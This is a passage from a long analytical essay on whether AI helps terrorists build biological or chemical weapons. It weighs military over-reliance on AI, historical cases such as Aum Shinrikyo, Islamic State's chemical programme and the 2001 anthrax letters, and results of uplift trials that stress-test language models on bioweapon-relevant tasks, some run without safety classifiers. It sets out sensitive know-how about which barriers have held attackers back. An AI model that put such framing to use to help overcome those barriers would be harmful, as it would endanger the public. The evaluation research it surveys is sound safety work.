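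Deaths that involve AI are not always evidence that people relied on it too much. Marcus thinks the biggest problem with the targeting in Gaza may have been the decision to tolerate many civilian deaths, however good or bad the algorithms were. If a commander picked targets by rolling dice, he writes, nobody would blame the dice. A commander who knows a system's error rate and accepts it has made a moral choice, and better information about the software wouldn't change that choice.

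### Compared with what?

Like uplift, the harm from over-reliance on AI has to be measured against a baseline, in this case human error, since people also misread scans and bomb the wrong building. The Western Journal cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths. He pointed to an analysis in which about half of the American-caused civilian casualties examined in Afghanistan resulted from mistaken identification.

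Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that machines fail in different ways from people, and that people have already used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable self-driving cars. This is a good reason to test for failures peculiar to machines, but not to ignore human error, because if an AI system really did make fewer deadly mistakes overall, rejecting it would lead to more deaths.

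Marcus is more open than Khlaaf to comparing AI with people. He thinks AI might help with logistics and planning while making more errors in targeting, and that nobody will know whether it helps until the armed forces study the harm to civilians. Like Khlaaf, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the system, but he would let them meet it by showing that the system does better than people.

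### Who doubts uplift

Few people in this debate flatly deny that AI could help an attacker. *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction*, an older ZME Science article by bioterrorism researchers, comes closer than most, but it calls the exact implications uncertain, and the rest of its headline warns that other AI systems "just might" help.

Khlaaf and colleagues are among those who think uplift is unproven. They call the CBRN danger hypothetical, but they don't try to show that a chatbot would be useless to a terrorist. Their phrase "unproven hypothesis" refers to the idea that more computing power brings unforeseen abilities, an idea on which governments had based some of their rules. Their paper is from 2024, and later trials could make "hypothetical" less accurate without weakening their case against military reliance on AI.

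Biosecurity scholars took a similar position that year in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They noted that biological attacks have been extremely rare and complained of hype, but said this was no reason to ignore AI. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge being hard to acquire and may create a false sense of security. If they are right, institutions can trust reassuring safety assessments too much, as well as chatbots.

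Raji and colleagues object more generally to what the scholar Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a seller's claims and then worries about the consequences. Fear that terrorists will misuse a highly capable model accepts the claim that the model is highly capable. They concede that misuse of language models is a credible threat, but say that people who dwell on it neglect the more ordinary hazard of products that don't work. Researchers can test, task by task, whether a model works well enough to help an attacker.

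Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risk of bioweapons "is real" and expect language models to be of some use to bioterrorists. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", since information about such weapons is already online. Amodei disputes this argument.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so the argument about slow adoption offers no reassurance about misuse. The essay proposes protecting the public by tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders, which Amodei also supports.

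Marcus, who is best known for criticising AI's reliability, accepts both dangers. When OpenAI reported early tests in which GPT-4 gave at most slight help towards creating a biological threat, Marcus replied that the research "shows no such thing" and that there was "plenty of reason to be concerned". Two years later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* that generative AI was nowhere near reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. The statements are compatible because an unreliable model could still help an attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

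### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The claim that dramatic dangers distract from ordinary ones is older than the dispute over CBRN weapons. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes that claim, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Khlaaf and colleagues apply the claim to CBRN weapons and to government policy.

Khlaaf and colleagues' best evidence is a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They link these thresholds to fears about CBRN weapons. Almost no model had reached the general threshold when they wrote, so the requirement didn't apply to the foundation models that armed forces were using. But this doesn't show that officials would have written rules for targeting software if nobody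 had mentioned bioweapons.

Khlaaf and West describe how concern about helping non-state actors build weapons could weaken scrutiny of AI's reliability. They say that broad tests of a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, are replacing tests for a defined use. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. According to Khlaaf and West, it chose broad capability tests, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experimentation. A model can pass every bioweapons test and still mistranslate Arabic, so it would be dangerous for a buyer to treat the pass as proof that the model is fit for intelligence work.

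Yet Khlaaf and West put much of the blame on the supposed AI race with China, which would push armed forces to hurry even if nobody feared terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan explain neglect at home differently. Protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories requires many agencies to cooperate over years, which they think the American government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier. If either explanation is right, talking less about CBRN weapons might do little to get the neglected work done.

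The best direct test of whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce that worry. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

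That goes too far, because the experiments dealt with threats to humanity's existence, not CBRN weapons, and measured how members of the public felt after reading headlines. The public can worry about two dangers at once more easily than an agency can fund testing for both. Hoes's own summary, published by the University of Zurich, is that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. For governments, there is little evidence either way. A better test would track whether one danger loses money, staff and hearings when the other gains them.

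### Addressing both

Many people reply that governments and developers can deal with both dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) grew out of meetings on biosecurity, cyberattacks, nuclear risk and military AI. It treats AI as a technology that can strengthen attackers while it spreads through "fallible institutions". It recommends incident reporting, better testing and government experts who can check companies' claims independently, all of which would help against both dangers. It also recommends limiting access to capabilities that favour attackers, and requiring independent review and usage records for military decision support.

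Khlaaf's engineering standard doesn't require anyone to stop testing for CBRN uplift. A developer could both block requests for help with biological weapons and refuse to sell its model for targeting until someone had written a safety case for that use. These tasks would need different specialists, so a company with a small safety team would still have to set priorities.

The two concerns can require conflicting measures, most sharply over open-weight models. People who fear uplift often want to restrict these models, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions would leave more institutions dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect them all at once. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that guarding a model's parameters would achieve much, since attackers can copy its behaviour or extract training data through ordinary access. They would rather keep personal data out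 of commercial models and separate those models from military systems. These measures might make targeting errors less likely but would do little to stop a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen.

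## What has held terrorist groups back so far

The fear that AI will help a terrorist make a pathogen rests on the belief, which Amodei holds, that a lack of help has held terrorists back. But a group can also fail because it is badly run, short of materials or afraid of the police, and many attackers never try to make a pathogen because a gun is easier. AI advice would help less with those obstacles. Most of the evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme and the anthrax letters of 2001.

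### A rich cult with trained scientists

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. It draws on interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues conducted with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research.

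The Aum Shinrikyo cult made serious attempts with two biological agents, botulinum toxin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1990 its members sprayed what they thought was the toxin from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either organism. He expects that even with one, the cult would have struggled to grow the organism, and its crude spraying would have harmed few people.

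Lack of skill was part of the problem. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of his report, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary from the Center for a New American Security.

But the cult also ignored information it already had. It tested its liquid on mice, which stayed healthy, and sprayed it anyway. A chatbot could have told the cult that the liquid was useless, but the test had already shown that. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara.

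Secrecy also held the cult back. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. In 1993, after neighbours complained about a foul-smelling substance raining down from a cult building, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Even this lax policing interrupted the programme several times.

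Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The cult did better with chemistry. Danzig thought that a properly trained person could make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, and the cult could buy the equipment and materials on the open market. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports that the first attack killed eight people and the second killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth subway victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

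Experts later said that the Tokyo attack could have killed thousands if the cult had released the sarin differently, HuffPost reports. Haste may partly explain why the death toll was lower. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara ordered the attack only two days beforehand, probably to head off a police raid. Police pressure may therefore have made the attack less deadly, even though it also prompted it.

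### An army with laboratories

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum lacked. At its height it ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them openly. Its payroll records show that more than 1,000 combatants took part in making chemical weapons, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. It advertised for scientists and attracted recruits from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated Islamic State crimes in Iraq, found that the group had also seized laboratories and equipment at the University of Mosul.

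Islamic State developed at least eight toxic agents and may have used chemical weapons in 37 attacks in Syria and Iraq, but these attacks caused only a handful of confirmed deaths. The group relied mostly on crude chlorine devices, and its mustard gas was weaker than the gas that armies used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions, rather than the chlorine, caused the deaths.

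The Islamic State had scientists, money and premises but couldn't turn them into a weapon that killed many people, and it had little time to improve. The Times of Israel's *IS chemical weapons capability degraded, analysts say* reports an assessment that the siege of Mosul and air strikes on the group's specialists had greatly reduced production. The Islamic State worked more openly than Aum Shinrikyo and was bombed by its enemies, while Aum had to hide its work, which made it hard to buy materials and get outside help.

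### A scientist with a secure laboratory

The anthrax letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on biological weapons for the US government and had access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible. If that is right, the attacker already had the skill, bacteria and facilities that Aum spent years trying to acquire. The harm was limited mainly because he sent the anthrax in letters to journalists and members of Congress, a method that reaches few people. The death toll is therefore weak evidence of how many people someone with his training could have killed.

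This case is the best historical support for the uplift view. In the two known non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, a professional succeeded where amateurs had failed. But Ivins also had a laboratory, and a chatbot can supply only some of his knowledge.

### Skill that protocols leave out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks even that overstates what a chatbot can supply. She notes that since the 1980s, people have predicted that each new technology, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would make biological weapons easy to produce. In her view, they confused access to written instructions with skill.

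Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory had trained staff and the support of a superpower, but it took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They needed three years of further tests to adapt the process to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

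Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge is more than tips that nobody has bothered to write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not notice that one of their habits is essential to an experiment. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. She has studied these problems with Kathleen Vogel, among others. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* lists their joint work *The Anthrax Diaries*, an anthropology of biological warfare.

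She argues that covert programmes are especially bad at building this knowledge because they usually start with little expertise and their secrecy measures stop members from learning. Aum fits this description well.

The Soviet evidence is limited because Stepnogorsk was producing a weapon for a superpower, while a small group that wanted to start an epidemic might not need industrial quantities. Such a group would avoid some of the difficulties of running a factory, but it would also have far fewer people to solve the rest.

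### Can a chatbot teach the missing skill?

Supporters of the uplift view, including Amodei, reply that AI can coach people through practical problems. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, such help can replace some knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, accepts that the need for tacit knowledge has held attackers back so far, but writes that this "reassurance is crumbling".

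Brent and McKelvey studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complicated chemistry and built a bomb, and tried to identify why he succeeded. They concluded that a language model could put the elements of his success into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to making viruses.

Both parts of this evidence leave room for doubt. Building the bomb required chemistry, where Danzig thought a trained person could follow a recipe, but it did not require growing living things. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, had praised biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence emerged that he had obtained anthrax or the means to make and spread it. The conversations with the models show that the advice was good, but not that a beginner could have used it.

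In response to the claim about coaching, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that only an expert would notice. Even perfect instructions are written knowledge that the user has to adapt to a particular laboratory. She thinks AI may help experts more, because they can judge its suggestions, though they would still have to test them.

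A beginner can judge advice by trying it. Suppose an experiment fails and a chatbot suggests five possible causes. An expert might dismiss three immediately, while a beginner has to test all five. If each test takes a day and the result is obvious, the beginner can make up for the missing expertise with a week's work. If each test takes a month, or a failure looks much like a success, the beginner will probably give up or carry on with something that doesn't work. Coaching should therefore help most with laboratory steps that give quick, clear results, and least with organising a secret team or delivering a weapon, where a group may not learn of its mistake until the attack has failed.

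An analysis published by the University of Cambridge suggests that AI may not transform the threat but could wear down the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. When a machine does the delicate work, nobody has to learn the skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes that skill as partly muscle memory and use of the senses, which people pick up from a mentor at the bench. Trials with novices can test how much of it a chatbot can teach.

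### Why most attackers choose guns and bombs

Most terrorists never face these problems, because they don't try to make such weapons. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security scholars at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, easy to get and dependable. They usually innovate by finding new uses for ordinary things. The Provisional IRA, for example, made bombs using a cheap Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about parking meters. Terrorists have quickly adopted new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but have been much slower to adopt new weapons.

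*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that terrorist groups tend to use established methods because a failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even the September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

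In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. That is about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

The argument is strongest for organisations with political aims and weakest for people who want destruction for its own sake. CSIS, like Righetti, makes an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals. Aum kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, when a conservative group would have stopped. Attackers also prefer simple weapons partly because the alternatives are hard, so if AI made a biological weapon much easier to build, some might choose one.

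### Conventional attacks with AI help

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, that AI is most likely to help terrorists carry out conventional attacks. He criticizes AI companies for concentrating on CBRN weapons and doing comparatively little about guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people a year. There are recorded cases of militants consulting AI about such attacks.

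The 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris that year killed 130. Brobst attributes the difference between these similar kinds of attack largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could help with. But the Paris attacks also involved a larger team and a supporting organisation, which AI can't easily give a lone attacker. CSIS expects a smaller effect, with AI making low-level attackers modestly more competent, because stress and inexperience ruin many attacks however good the plan.

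Brobst wants companies to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN ones. Whether they should depends on the number of deaths as well as the number of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI increases that by a quarter, adding 2,000 deaths. In Righetti's scenario, a future AI without new safeguards adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics, so the rarer danger is still larger. But the comparison again depends on how willing people are to attack. If they are only a tenth as willing as he assumes, epidemics add about 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the conventional danger becomes larger.

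### The same history, read two ways

The journalist and terrorism scholar Peter Bergen, writing in September 2026, agrees with the sceptics about the past. After September 11, American officials became preoccupied with terrorists who might obtain weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who drew him a sketch, and had boasted, almost certainly falsely, of having material for a bomb. Fear that Iraq might give al-Qaeda such weapons helped lead to the 2003 invasion, though Iraq had none. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The war also helped create the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

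Glazzard and his co-authors draw a lesson about AI from the same episode. They fear that repeated talk of a hypothetical danger makes it seem more plausible and may push governments into counterproductive action. Their second example is President Obama's 2009 warning that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

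Bergen, by contrast, thinks earlier groups failed because the barriers were so high, and that AI and synthetic biology may now lower them. He points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 people responsible for five major jihadist attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject. He also cites Stanford University researchers who announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which were harmless to people. He says the warnings this time come from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians.

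These reasons differ in strength. Aum's biological programme failed and the Islamic State's chemical weapons were ineffective despite educated recruits, so a lack of education cannot be the only obstacle. The Stanford viruses show what specialists can do with AI and a good laboratory, and Bergen accepts that such work is still highly complex. Industry leaders know their models well but, like Amodei, have a commercial motive. Bergen's central point doesn't depend on any of these reasons. If high barriers explain why attacks have been rare, and those barriers fall, the past will no longer be a good guide to the future.

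Glazzard and his co-authors would answer that attacks with weapons of mass destruction have been rare partly because of attackers' preferences, and that AI doesn't change those preferences. Inability and lack of interest probably each explain different cases. Aum wanted a biological weapon and couldn't make one, while Mateen, as far as anyone knows, never wanted one.

### Forecasting from a handful of cases

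Bleek warns against generalising from a case as strange as Aum, a cult whose members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. There are also too few cases to support firm conclusions. Neither of the two known attempts to spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon caused mass casualties, but even if such attempts succeeded half the time, two in a row would fail one time in four.

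Counting the years without such an epidemic helps only a little more in estimating the risk. Righetti puts the yearly risk at 0.15% before a major AI advance and 1.0% after it. The chance of 30 years without an epidemic is about 96% at the lower rate and about 74% at the higher one, so 30 such years favour the lower rate by only about 1.3 to one. They are strong evidence against very high estimates, because at a yearly risk of 10% there would be only about a 4% chance of 30 years without an epidemic.

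The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Aum's biological attacks went unnoticed at the time, and outsiders learned the details only because its leaders went to prison for other crimes and later agreed to talk. A more careful group that failed might have left no trace, and nobody can count the people who considered a biological weapon and decided it was too hard. Those people matter a great deal to a forecast about AI because they are the most likely to change their minds if the work becomes easier.

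Danzig and his colleagues compared the danger from extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which "many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless", as CNAS (2011) quotes them. Aum failed repeatedly before it made sarin, and Fox News summarised the lesson of their report as that even a seemingly marginal group can succeed with persistence and luck. A roulette player knows the odds, but nobody knows them for terrorist groups. If AI does make biological weapons easier to build, more groups will be able to build them before there are any new cases to count.

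## Trials of AI help for novices in biology

Researchers can test whether AI makes beginners more capable by recruiting volunteers, giving AI to some and only the internet to the rest, and comparing how well the two groups do harmless versions of the work an attack would require. Most such studies are about biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten studies earlier than their own, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology.

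Biology gets this attention partly because it worries AI companies most. It is also easier to test than a field like nuclear weapons, where researchers can't give volunteers nuclear material to practise on. Many of the skills needed to make a dangerous virus are ones biologists also use on harmless viruses, so volunteers can attempt real laboratory work without putting anyone at risk.

### How a trial works

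In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the AI and use the rest, the control group, as a baseline. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the AI, and the effect of their enthusiasm could be mistaken for an effect of the technology. A 2023 classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to find information relevant to dangerous biology had no control group, so it couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

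In good trials, researchers also publish their main measure of success before they start, so that they can't pick whichever result looks most striking at the end, and the people who judge the work don't know who had AI. The volunteers always know, so their expectations can still affect how hard they try.

Volunteers in desk trials answer questions or write plans for specialists to mark, while those in laboratory trials have to make an experiment work. Desk trials are easier to run, but they can't test tacit knowledge.

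### Early planning trials

The first controlled trials came out in 2024 and tested models that are now long out of date. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well, using models from summer 2023. The difference between their plans was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, but with so few teams the trial could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which also wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

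Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a rigorous test of it. They considered most of the available studies speculative or weak in method and openness. This criticism applies equally to reassuring and alarming studies. Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much since. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment in which no company's model report met a proposed standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

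Anthropic's 2025 planning trial found a larger effect. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten members, so one or two unusually good planners could have changed its average a lot.

The higher figure falls within the range Amodei gave when he wrote that models might double or triple the likelihood of success. But a plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. If a single mistake would ruin an attack, a plan that contains it fails whether the rest is 40% or 90% correct.

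### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Righetti, whose risk model requires this kind of evidence, was one of the senior researchers.

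The 153 participants had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in a biological science. The trial randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological output, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

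Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

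| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. Active Site writes that many experts had expected AI to help more.

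The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but excluding those who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

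Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at each later step too, so these results are not independent of one another. Still, they suggest that AI helped people begin work they might otherwise not have attempted.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. They also lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the work ended but before they knew who had used AI. The trial was harder in other ways, because a determined attacker could spend more than 156 hours and ask other people for help under some pretext. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published reflections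 on the trial by one of the researchers, who accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate AI's real-world effect.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

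Chance can hide a real effect in a trial of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 4% to 8%. On average, about three people in the internet group and six in the AI group would complete them, but the internet group would still come out ahead by chance in roughly one trial in ten. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 6% chance, the internet group would come out ahead in a little over four trials in ten. Hong and colleagues found the internet group ahead, a result that is therefore about four times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles success, which is weak evidence against a doubling.

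The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In the risk model described earlier, Righetti imagined a trial in which AI raised science graduates' success by ten percentage points. At the top of the interval, AI would have raised completion by about that much, from 6.6% to about 17%. The tasks were not identical to the ones he imagined, but the comparison suggests that mid-2025 models probably fell short of his scenario, though the trial can't quite rule it out.

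Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks, which gave them far more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one on the main measure by coincidence. At the estimated ratio, a novice with a 20% chance of success without AI would have about a 28% chance with it. Under their model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

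This estimate is more tentative than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also relies on the assumption that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. The best guess is that these models give a small benefit, though they may give none, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely.

### Better results at a desk

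Another study from the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets, and their overall accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group.

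The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI as without it, and novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Experts working without AI had been scored on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical problems in virology, for instance, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison shows that novices with AI and plenty of time can answer more of these questions than hurried experts without it, but it falls far short of showing that the novices have become experts.

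Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet, while 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer problems. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have used them better than most beginners would. Nearly nine in ten of the participants who had AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

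The exception among the eight sets was a long design problem in virology, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Everyone had been given the most important scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues think this meant the problem required reading rather than searching. If they are right, some of AI's advantage on the other problems came from finding the right source quickly. The evidence for this is weak, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

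In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute also found that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That finding doesn't show whether novices can do more with the models than without them.

### Why desk results don't carry over to the laboratory

The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Experienced scientists may have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less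 in the laboratory.

But the results across the tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway, and AI helped most clearly with this task. AI gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, although much of that task is planning done on a computer.

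In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why. The DNA task begins with choosing materials, which participants can do without touching any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so poor practical skills seemed to have stopped the other 44.

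Many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. Only 33 people used the right ones in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of these 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

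This finding supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that beginners can't tell good advice from bad, but it weakens the claim that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Bad advice is also a problem that better models can fix. The reanalysis can't show how many people would have succeeded with the right materials, because those who chose them were probably more able to begin with.

Participants may also have failed to use the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. In the desk study, models working alone often outscored novices who used them, by 49% to 25% on one test of molecular biology. Yet people in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so asking more questions doesn't seem to be enough.

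Desk-test questions are also tidier than laboratory problems. Experts write them in precise technical language and usually include the information needed for an answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, decide what matters and describe it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory problems in November 2026. It points out that existing tests often use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work.

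Participants in the desk study who had AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A wrong answer may take weeks to discover in a laboratory.

### A larger planning trial

Zhang's participants answered questions with known answers, but Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked novices to write complete attack plans, which is closer to what a terrorist would need. The biological part of their trial, published in July 2026, had 139 participants in three groups. One group planned with an unreleased AI model from the start, another had only the internet, and the third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Specialists marked the plans without knowing who had used AI.

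The model gave no material uplift in biology, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the researchers set a high bar. To count, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appear both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised.

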